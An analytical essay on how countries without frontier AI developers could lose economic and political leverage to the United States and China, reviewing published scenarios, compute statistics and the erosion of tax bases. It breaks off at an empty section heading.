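# How citizens of countries without frontier AI could lose leverage to foreign AI powers

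## What gives citizens leverage, and why might it pass abroad?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. In 2026, only companies from the United States and China build it, with China's some months behind. Most other countries are customers. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it.

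If AI takes over much of the work that people now do, wages and the taxes on them could shrink in many countries while the profits go to firms in just two. Other countries might become client states, which are formally independent but rely on a stronger state for money, technology or protection, and are careful to keep their policies acceptable to it. The investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted something like this in 2017.

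The worry concerns power as well as income. A country might grow richer by buying foreign AI while its citizens, or its government, lose leverage, which is the ability to change what another party does by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs. A nurse's threat to resign gives her leverage if the hospital cannot run without nurses, cannot easily replace her, and believes she will leave. Without those conditions she loses that leverage, even though she is as skilled as before. AI matters here mainly because it gives the hospital an alternative to employing her.

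### What a government needs from its people

A government usually needs its citizens to pay taxes, work, serve in the army and administration, and vote or give their consent in some other way.

Taxes come mostly from what people earn, spend and own. Companies pay a much smaller share. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, puts corporate taxes in 2022 at 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The taxes people pay depend on their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour for over a century.

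Working for the state gives people less visible leverage over it. Soldiers, police officers and clerks can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats their families risks losing their cooperation. Governments also need consent, even where nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that collecting taxes and keeping order depend on most people complying without force, and that even a dictator has to worry about coups and uprisings.

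These needs have shaped what governments do for people. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues hold that states paid for schools and widened political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Drago and Laine cite a much older example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron later let states arm much of the population, including farmers. Rulers then needed these people more, power spread out, and inequality fell.

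### The argument that AI removes the need

Drago and Laine think AI could have the opposite effect. They argue that states, companies and bureaucracies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. If AI systems could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, companies would have little reason to hire, and the state would collect its money from the companies that make or use AI. Schools and welfare systems would no longer pay for themselves by producing taxable workers, so a government concerned about its budget and its rivals would have a reason to cut them. People would then struggle to force the government to restore the spending, because they would have no work to withhold and little money to organise with.

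Some jobs, such as teaching, might survive because customers want a human to do them. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but somebody must also have a reason to fund the school.

The essays take their title from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many such countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource and little from taxing their people's work. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to build up other industries, and because an oil state still needs people in its army and ministries. As a rough test, they suggest that the curse is taking hold if the revenue of ordinary countries starts to look like that of Norway, where oil brings in about 30%, or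 Saudi Arabia, where it brings in 75%.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a broader argument. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without them. The researchers think the implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen it absent. They trace how citizens could lose this influence over the state through changes in revenue, security and law. Officials have less reason to develop people's skills when the budget relies on AI profits. Automated surveillance and weapons replace officers who might have refused orders. AI systems that draft and interpret laws could make those laws harder for citizens to understand or contest. All this can happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry or company adopts AI to save money or keep up with rivals.

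The state could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who used to fund the state would then live on its payments, which would give the state leverage over them.

The two works differ on who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly fear a small group of people who control the AI. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that all humans, including politicians, lose control of economies and governments that AI systems largely run.

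Both arguments depend on a demanding condition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The objection seems fair for the end state, in which human work is worth almost nothing, but it is weaker for the early steps, because a government's need for its people can fall by a tenth or a third long before it reaches zero.

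Voting poses a harder problem for the argument, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes and would presumably use them to defend their schools and pensions. Drago and Laine concede that an incentive does not determine what a society will do, and that Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, avoided the resource curse. They answer that competition between states gradually weakens those that spend heavily on people who bring in no return. Such a tendency is plausible, but its strength is an empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from oil states.

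### When the AI belongs to foreigners

Any leverage citizens get from voting is limited to their own government. A German or a Kenyan has no say in who governs the United States or China.

Both works mostly describe a state that can tax the AI companies. Drago and Laine expect control to concentrate among AI developers, the states where they are based, and the makers of the chips, robots and electricity they need. A country with none of these may lose taxes on wages without gaining comparable taxes on AI. Its government would then be poorer than the oil-rich ruler in the analogy and, unlike that ruler, would still need whatever its people could pay.

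Citizens have leverage over their own government through taxes, work, service and votes. Their government may or may not have leverage over the AI power, the state whose firms build frontier AI and which can control access to it. Either kind of leverage can weaken while the other holds.

Events in June 2026 illustrate a government's weakness abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the US Department of Commerce ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Citizens of those countries still had the same votes, jobs and tax bills, and so the same leverage over their own governments, but this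 gave them no leverage over a decision in Washington.

The reverse could happen in a country that controls something AI builders need, such as a rare mineral. Its government might negotiate good terms with Washington or Beijing and fund itself from the proceeds, while its citizens lost influence over it because it no longer needed their taxes. The losses can also reinforce each other, because a government funded by an AI power relies more on that power and less on its own citizens.

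The leverage that citizens lose may pass to a foreign company or government. Suppose a national tax office replaces most of its clerks with an AI service from abroad. The clerks can no longer halt the office's work by striking. If only one company offers a good enough service, that company gains leverage because it can threaten to halt the work by withdrawing. If the company's home government can order it to stop serving foreigners, that government gains leverage, even if the company would much rather keep the customer.

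But if the tax office can switch between several suppliers, or can run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) on its own machines, the clerks lose their leverage without any foreigner gaining much. Because leverage can disappear without passing to anyone else, a country could shield itself from every kind of foreign pressure while its workers lost their bargaining power.

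### Who holds compute, models and money

The balance between these outcomes depends partly on who has the resources to build AI. The most important resource is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. The compute figures in the table below come from *Geopolitics of AI*, in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates national shares from customs records and domestic chip production. The other figures come from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, and from coverage of it by The Next Web (2026) and Quartz.

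| Measure | United States | China | Other countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% in total | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | The Next Web |
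| Data centres | 5,427 | 449 | Germany and the United Kingdom about 525 each | Quartz |

The American share of compute is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's analysis, reports that the United States took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and faces export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share higher, at about 90%. Their figure is based on who controls compute, while Epoch AI's is based on where chips end up, which may explain some of the difference.

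Forecasters also don't expect the rest of the world to catch up with the United States soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of world compute, China about 15%, and all other countries outside the United States about 11%.

The remaining rows need careful reading. Germany and Britain each have more data centres than China, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that both play only a marginal part in AI supercomputing, so the number of data centres is a poor guide to AI computing capacity. Some models count as "notable" because of their citations or historical importance, so a French or Korean entry does not mean that its developer is at the frontier. Private investment overstates the gap in ability. The United States spent 23 times as much as China in 2025, but The Next Web puts its lead in model performance at under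 three percentage points. The revenue gap is also wider than the performance gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

None of these figures measures leverage directly, because AI infrastructure can be located in one country but owned or controlled from another. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is close to the share located in the United States, but customers anywhere may be renting the machines. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. A government with a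 company's headquarters or factory on its territory has control only if it also has the legal power to command the firm and the will to use that power. The June 2026 order showed that the United States has both.

### Middle powers and poorer countries

AI-lagging countries have no frontier AI developer of their own, and they range from Malawi to Japan. Middle powers are AI-lagging countries with a capable state and an advanced or large economy, such as Germany, Japan, India or Canada.

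*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines middle powers differently, as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others deploy AI models, through their market, regional weight or rules. It sets the frontier at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, the threshold in a 2025 California law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it, on estimates as of July 2026. The sample includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the sample. But drafting a rule is easier than making a foreign company obey it, and only 22% of the provisions the paper maps are in binding law. For questions of leverage, the size of a jurisdiction's economy and the strength of its state seem a better guide.

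A middle power can withhold access to its market, where foreign firms want to sell. A few also control a chokepoint, which is a supply-chain input that few can provide and that others cannot quickly replace. Taiwan is the strongest example, since one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

Poorer countries have smaller markets and seldom have comparable leverage. Some hope to gain a place in the AI supply chain by using cheap electricity to produce compute for export. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, tested this strategy with a trade model of 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices, so the cost of producing compute differs between countries by only 12 to 20%. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power. Buyers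 look for enforceable data rules, stable regulation and a friendly government, which many poorer countries find harder to provide than electricity.

Citizens of some poorer countries also have less leverage over their own governments even before AI replaces workers. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mining provides about a third of state revenue, according to Drago and Laine, so the government there needs its people's taxes less.

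## What do published scenarios say will happen to countries without frontier AI?

Several published scenarios describe, step by step, how countries without frontier AI might lose leverage. Each one shows what would have to happen for them to lose it, but is not evidence that they will. The oldest dates from 2017, so readers can compare it with what has happened since.

### Kai-Fu Lee's prediction

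In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2017 New York Times essay, Lee predicted that AI tools would replace bank tellers, telemarketers, paralegals and radiologists, and later control the machines that replace drivers and factory workers. He thought AI would mostly destroy jobs, whereas earlier technologies had also created new kinds of work. Companies that make or use AI would earn enormous profits. Governments would lose the taxes that workers had paid and would have to support the unemployed, so they would need to tax AI companies heavily.

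Lee thought the United States and China could manage that because they have the companies, but other countries could not. Most of the profit would go to the two leaders, since a better product attracts more users, whose data improves the product and draws in more talent. Many developing countries also have growing populations, which would become a burden if most of the added people were displaced workers. To avoid poverty, these countries would have to negotiate with whichever leader supplied most of their AI. The supplier would send welfare subsidies in exchange for letting its companies keep profiting from their users. Lee expected American firms to dominate in developed countries and Chinese firms in most developing ones.

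Nine years later, the concentration is clear, although the United States has so much more compute than China that AI looks concentrated in one country more than two. The four American internet companies Lee named are all among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

Lee's explanation, that data made the strong stronger, has held up less well. Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario project, treats compute as the resource that increasingly decides which countries can build advanced AI, run it widely and profit from it. That is worse for poor countries with large populations, which might at least have bargained with their data.

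Lee also misjudged the technology. He knew of no path from the tools of 2017 to general AI, and he thought AI was poorly suited to creativity, planning and work that crosses several fields, such as a trial lawyer's. By June 2026, according to Europe 2031, AI wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies and was beginning to run its own research. If anything, this strengthens his warning, because more capable AI puts more highly paid work at risk, along with the taxes on it.

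Lee's argument depends most on the claim that other countries cannot tax the companies' profits. Lee supports this claim only by saying where the companies are based, and does not consider whether a country could tax what foreign firms sell to its people.

The subsidy is the oddest part, because a supplier would gain from paying it only if the dependent country's users brought in more than it cost, and people without jobs have little to spend except the subsidy itself. The supplier's government would in effect be paying its own companies to serve foreigners. It would need to want something else from the country, such as minerals, a military base or diplomatic support, and it might get those without paying. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests in an interview with Tom Reed that a dominant power might want a country's land or resources, and that a country without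 economic leverage could do little about it.

### Europe 2031, year by year

Later writers focus more on access than on subsidies. The most detailed story is *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a novella published on 11 June. It follows a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously, and a European who founds a successful start-up in Silicon Valley. The group, which includes AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, says such a future is plausible enough for Europe to take very seriously, though the story is not a prediction.

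The scenarios assume that within years AI will change economies at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the best models will remain far more useful than the alternatives. They also assume a shortage of compute. In the forecast behind Europe 2031, the capacity of the world's AI data centres grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth slows from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25, mainly because the industry cannot make enough of the machines that print advanced chips. In the story, demand still exceeds supply. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, reports that Europe begins the story about 16 gigawatts behind the United States and ends it more than 200 behind.

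Europe 2031 covers real events up to mid-2026 in its opening chapters, then moves into invented ones. In the opening chapters, European officials take DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, as proof that compute hardly matters. The European Union announces a €200 billion AI fund, but most of it is repackaged money and private investment it hopes to attract. By the summer of 2026, Washington is choosing which "trusted partners" see new models first, and Europe has 5% of the world's AI compute while America has 80%.

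In one published scenario, an open-source model with strong hacking abilities sets off a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027, in which criminals lock organisations out of their systems and demand payment. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI to be more independent suffer most. The attacks subside only after the US and China ban openly released frontier models. European organisations then have to rely even more on closed systems from American companies.

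In one scenario, Washington presses the Netherlands in 2028 to stop ASML from selling its older machines to China. ASML is a Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips, and AI developers everywhere depend on it. The Dutch get little support from other European governments and give in, without Europe getting anything in return.

In one published scenario, the United States starts rationing the capacity to run frontier AI in 2029. It sorts countries into tiers and keeps most of the capacity for itself and a few allies. Most of Europe is in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. The European Union considers using its strongest trade countermeasure to get into a higher tier, but too few governments vote for it. European growth falls well behind America's.

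In one scenario, many European manufacturers are struggling by 2030. The leading American AI company buys carmakers and toolmakers for their floor space and industrial data, and converts car plants into robot factories. Unemployment and welfare costs rise while the tax base shrinks. Debt spirals in France and then in southern Europe, putting pressure on the euro. China offers credit across the continent, hoping to draw European countries away from the United States.

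In one scenario, the American vice-president tells the Dutch, French and German leaders in 2031 to hand over control of ASML or lose access to American compute. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone. In Schaefer's account of the ending, Europe gives in.

In this scenario, European governments first lose leverage over Washington, and Europe loses industry, jobs and tax revenue as a result. In Lee's essay, countries lose jobs and profits first and become politically dependent last.

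Countries that turn to China for AI might still depend on a foreign supplier. In *White flag festival*, a scenario from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, Russia depends on Chinese AI and robots in 2029. Beijing, unhappy with Russia's weak economy, quietly sets new conditions for continued access, and Chinese companies send out "security updates" that give Beijing operational oversight.

### Objections to Europe 2031

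The scenario depends most on a large and lasting frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheaper or open alternatives. If European firms could do nearly as well with a free model, the rationing it describes in 2029 would be only a nuisance. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, disputes the premise that frontier models are "core to all value", as she sums it up. She adds that tying European industry more closely to American AI companies would lead to further capture.

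In the scenario by Juijn and colleagues, the United States and China both ban freely downloadable models in 2027, which removes the free alternative to frontier AI. This is a strong assumption, because the two countries would have to agree on the ban in the middle of a race, and neither could recall models that people had already downloaded. Those older models would lose their value only if the frontier kept moving quickly, so the ban's effect also depends on the scenario's assumption of fast progress.

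The scenario's timetable is also tight. Europe loses half the compute it gets from America in 2029, and by 2030 its carmakers are distressed enough for a foreign company to buy them. In that year or two, foreign rivals would have to reorganise their factories around AI, cut prices and take European customers, and industries have seldom changed that fast, even when the technology was ready.

Europe holds ASML throughout the scenario, and both AI powers need it. In 2028, when Washington wants a favour, Europe could ask for guaranteed access, but it does not. The scenario attributes this to the Union's habit of consensus and careful procedure, which served it well in calmer times. Critics quoted by Schaefer find the picture too dark. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe calls it unfair to portray Commission officials as out of touch with AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute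 says the story ignores successes such as the EU's code of practice for large models. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface is more sympathetic to the scenario. She says European policymakers dismissed competition at the frontier without acknowledging how big a bet that was.

Events have given the scenario some support. Schaefer points out that the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models for foreigners came two days after the scenario was published, though the scenario had no such block before 2029. The suspension showed that Washington could cut off its allies, which was one of the less doubtful premises. But a short suspension is weak evidence that losing access would ruin those allies, or that countries would end up permanently ranked.

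A critique from the National University of Singapore warns that scenarios make some futures vivid and obscure others. Europe 2031 describes what happens if Europe does too little, but not what it would cost to prepare for a shortage that never came.

### Leicht's permanent periphery

Europe 2031 credits Leicht's advice with heavily shaping its final storyline. His own essay describes a quieter decline, in which nobody issues an ultimatum and living standards keep rising.

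In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht assumes for the sake of argument that AI progress continues or speeds up, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate both the economy and relations between states. He then asks what happens to the 193 countries that have no frontier developer to tax or regulate.

American companies and officials have reasons to serve Americans first. They worry that foreigners will copy a model by training on its answers, that criminals or hostile states will misuse it, and that there won't be enough compute for everyone. Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026 to a short list of organisations that included no foreign firms or governments. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start, which they reportedly used to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Leicht expects such head starts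 to matter more once models can do valuable research or improve production.

He gives two reasons to think that being slightly behind will be a serious disadvantage. First, companies that follow the leaders cheaply are finding it harder to pay for enough compute, and Chinese firms seem to be giving up on releasing their models openly. The free alternative might therefore disappear even without the ban in Europe 2031, which makes the ban less important to the argument. Second, in direct contests such as financial trading or defence against hackers, a model has to beat the opponent's, so there may be no fixed level of capability that is good enough.

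Even so, Leicht thinks middle powers are most likely to reach the periphery through their own choices. In this scenario, a government that fears dependence favours domestic AI, first in public purchasing and then by restricting foreign products. Domestic AI is worse, so the firms that use it have higher costs or poorer products than their foreign competitors, much as firms do when energy is expensive. The government then has to protect those firms too, so the protected part of the economy grows. Reopening becomes more painful every year because the rest of the world keeps advancing.

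South Korea and Taiwan sheltered their industries and later competed abroad. Leicht responds that such economies caught up because they were growing faster than the rest of the world. An ageing middle power that protected its industries while AI sped up growth elsewhere would fall further behind.

People in a country without frontier AI might live well. Its economy still grows, and it can buy some foreign technology, perhaps months or years late. But its exports, such as Japanese machines or Milanese suits, buy a smaller and smaller share of what the world produces. The country has little that the AI powers want, cannot match their armies, and has no say in how AI develops.

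The last step in Leicht's scenario, from a shrinking share of the world economy to a loss of influence, is questionable because a small economy can still hold something that others need. The Netherlands produces a tiny share of world output but has the chip-equipment maker ASML. Leicht accepts this, and recommends that countries build up positions that AI will make more valuable, such as chip equipment or advanced manufacturing. His scenario is therefore a warning about countries that protect everything and end up with nothing scarce to sell. It gives less reason to think that slower growth alone would leave a country powerless.

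Leicht writes mostly about middle powers. For poorer countries, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) offers a historical comparison. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, because the industrial revolution reached Mali so slowly.

A given delay creates a larger income gap when growth is faster. Suppose a poor country follows the same path as a rich one, ten years later. If incomes grow by 2% a year, the poor country has about 82% of the rich country's income at any given time. If they grow by 20% a year, it has about 16%. In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

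### Davidson's case of one country outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, describes a much larger divergence. He writes in its newsletter that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will probably run on American data centres under American jurisdiction, which by default would make the United States economically dominant. His example of such dominance is a country that produces 99% of world output.

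The reasoning comes from an earlier essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have mostly grown exponentially, which means by a roughly constant percentage each year. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots do all the work, because a country could then use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. The growth rate itself would rise. In the simplest model, output at time t is

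Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

where Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 per year, they initially grow at 2% and 1%. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and after 45 years they are 20 and about 1.8. The larger country's share of total output has risen from two-thirds to more than nine-tenths, without it taking anything from the smaller one.

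Davidson then tests the model against objections. In the model each country grows alone, but real countries trade, so what counts is the size of the trading bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, and the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (That is roughly the result if the ratio of American output to everybody else's goes from 1:3 to 8:3.)

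No country makes everything it needs. Losing ASML's machines, for instance, would badly hurt American chip production. Davidson replies that a leading country could accept a temporary loss, or separate from its partners gradually, if its economy would then double at least once a year.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious problem for the argument that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can copy what leaders have to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and AI might speed this up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make money by, for example, teaching a German factory to build better robots with the machines it already has. Germany would then have the robots. To prevent that, the US government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales. Davidson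 concludes that the leader probably could outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, which would put many middle powers on the winning side.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that spying and copying happen at human speed, so a country whose AI was making years of progress in months could gain a large lead before others had copied much. This is a fair point about designs and software, but it is weaker where the factories are abroad.

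The 99% figure is therefore an extreme case. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. The newsletter also says that middle powers with secure access to frontier AI might stay economically relevant indefinitely, because most of the factories, expertise and labour that AI needs are in other countries.

### Carnegie's four possible worlds

Europe 2031, Leicht and Davidson all assume rapid progress and a large advantage for the leader. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats both as unknowns. It describes four worlds, one for each combination of fast or slow progress at the frontier and a large or small advantage for the leader (the "frontier premium").

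Fast progress with a large premium produces what the three researchers call Chokepoint World. In this scenario, more compute keeps bringing large improvements, AI companies learn to stop others copying their models, and American export controls hold China back. The United States then has the means and the motive to keep its best systems from foreigners, especially as those systems gain military uses. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government that expects AI to decide wars will guard its systems from third countries as well as from its rival. The winners are the United States and countries that can make it reluctant to cut them off, for example because they supply a vital part, while countries without comparable leverage lose.

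The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Winter-Levy and colleagues stress that each calls for a different strategy, and the two variables do much to determine who would gain and who would lose.

The Tiered Access scenario fits a world where AI progress is slow but the best models still have a large advantage over others. Their owners can ration access, which benefits the AI power and its allies in the upper tier. But a country in a lower tier falls behind more slowly than it would if progress were fast, so it has time to bargain or find another supplier.

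In Transform or Die, AI progress is fast, but good alternatives to any one model are widely available, so no government can gain much leverage by withholding its own. Countries whose companies and ministries reorganise quickly do well and take markets from slower ones. Workers could lose bargaining power everywhere, since cheap and capable AI would be on sale in every country.

In the Adopt for Advantage scenario, progress is slow and the premium is small, so AI resembles earlier business software. Buyers can choose between suppliers and gain by using AI well, while countries that spent heavily on their own frontier models gain little from the investment. Citizens and governments both keep most of their present leverage.

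Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the variables are connected, because progress that depends on ever more compute favours whoever has the most compute. They add that the world may move from one quadrant to another. They favour holding a supply-chain chokepoint because it helps in nearly all of the four quadrants, and most in the dangerous ones.

The bleaker scenarios in the matrix all depend on the leader having a large and lasting advantage. This includes Lee's, even though he expected no general AI. The evidence for such an advantage was mixed in 2026. American models led China's only narrowly, but a small lead in test scores can matter a great deal in a contest such as hacking. Leicht advised on Europe 2031, and both Davidson and the Carnegie researchers refer to his work on access, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

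| Scenario | Who loses leverage | To whom | By what route | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Most governments outside the United States and China | The country that supplies their AI | Lost jobs and untaxable profits, then reliance on foreign subsidies | No dates given |
| Europe 2031 | The European Union and its members | The US government and American AI companies | Rationed access, buyouts, falling tax revenue, threat over ASML | About five years |
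| Leicht | Mainly middle powers that shut out foreign AI | Countries with frontier AI | Protection raises costs and their share of world output shrinks | Gradually |
| Forethought (Davidson) | Everyone outside the leading country or bloc | That country or bloc, probably American-led | Growth that speeds up with size, if technology does not spread | Within years once output doubles every couple of years |
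| Winter-Levy and colleagues, Chokepoint World | Countries without a place in the supply chain | The US government | Restrictions on the best models | Quickly, but without dates |

### What the scenarios say about citizens

In nearly every row, the loser is a government or a whole country. Citizens appear less often, and the scenarios mostly describe what happens to them, not what they do.

Lee describes citizens of dependent countries as displaced workers who need an income. Even in the United States and China, he would pay it only to people in financial need who retrain or do a set number of hours of voluntary care work, so officials would decide who had done enough. In a dependent country, a foreign government would provide the money. The country's own government would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and those citizens could not vote the foreign government out.

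Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) presents citizens mainly as people who lose their jobs and voters who dislike AI. It calls for a positive vision to win those voters over, arguing that warnings alone are unlikely to get difficult reforms passed. It says little about what voters might demand from their own governments as unemployment rises, although the 2030 crisis would presumably bring some of those governments down.

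Leicht makes the clearest distinction between groups of citizens. American workers who fear for their jobs can elect a government with the power to tax AI companies, take them over or stop automation, while workers elsewhere can elect only governments without that power. Leicht says less about the influence these workers would have at home, where his scenario is better for them than it first appears. A walled-off economy still runs on its people's labour and taxes, so their government would still need them. They could keep considerable influence over it even if they lost all influence abroad. The open economy that Leicht prefers might reverse this, if access to the best AI made the country stronger abroad and its workers easier to replace.

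Davidson imagines superintelligent AI that its makers have built to refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. People in the middle powers could then be very rich and live freely even though their countries had little economic power. Their freedom would depend on the design of a foreign system, and Davidson doubts that anyone could easily verify that design.

In Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy and colleagues expect American allies to lobby for access to frontier AI, particularly for government agencies, while the public everywhere faces sharp restrictions. If the lobbying succeeded, an allied government's police, tax office and army would have some of the most capable AI in the world, but its citizens, including journalists and opposition parties, would have weaker AI.

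## How could a country lose its tax base to foreign AI firms?

Kai-Fu Lee assumes that most countries cannot tax the profits of AI companies, and tax law partly supports him. A government can nearly always tax its own residents' wages and spending, but its legal right to tax a foreign company's profit, under treaties and its own law, is often weak or missing. If AI shifts income from residents' wages to foreign companies' profits, the country's tax base (the income, spending and property that its government can tax) could shrink relative to the economy, or even in absolute terms.

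### From wages to foreign profits

Most rich countries tax labour more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average EU tax rate at 37% on labour income, including social contributions, and 19.6% on capital income. The gap ranges from about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia.

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, describes how replacing workers with AI could reduce tax revenue. When a company replaces an employee with AI, the money it used to pay her becomes profit, which the government taxes at a lower rate than wages. If the profit goes to a company with its headquarters abroad, the government may have no right to tax it at all. If the savings reach customers as lower prices or free services, there is no extra profit to tax. Meanwhile,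 the government has to support the people who lost their jobs.

The first step might not happen on a large scale. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AI not going reduce labors share of income or destroy tax base* (2026) that most displaced workers will move to new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technological change. They would then keep paying tax on their wages, and the government would lose little revenue. The rest of the argument matters only if many workers end up without jobs or with much lower pay, or if profits grow much faster than wages.

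### Why a foreign seller may owe no profit tax

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office, a factory or an agent who regularly concludes contracts for it. The rule dates from the 1920s, when a company usually needed premises or people in a country to do a lot of business there. An AI developer needs neither, because a firm in Lyon can buy a subscription from a company in San Francisco, and the model can run in a data centre in a third country. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives the example of Google, which could earn billions from advertising in France and owe no French corporate tax as long as it had no significant physical presence there.

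France can still charge value-added tax (VAT), a consumption tax that sellers collect, if a French consumer buys the subscription. But businesses can normally reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases, so the government collects nothing extra from the sale when the customer is a business, as it usually is when AI replaces an employee.

Many large technology companies open local offices, which lets the host country tax their local profit, but that profit is often small. Suppose the French subsidiary of an AI company sells €100 million of subscriptions. It pays €90 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for the right to sell the model, and spends €7 million on staff and offices. That leaves €3 million of taxable profit. At a rate of 25%, France collects €750,000, or less than 1% of sales.

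French inspectors could challenge the €90 million fee because related companies are supposed to charge each other what unrelated companies would. But developers rarely sell such rights to outsiders, so the inspectors have no good price to compare it with. In *Position*, a paper on AI taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) expect frontier AI companies to avoid tax this way because their main assets are intangible and easy to move between subsidiaries.

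If AI firms follow the pattern of older technology companies, their home countries could collect much of the tax. Google pays more than 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, which generates less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust. The low-tax country in the French example would also collect some tax, but much of the gain would go to shareholders.

### A worked example

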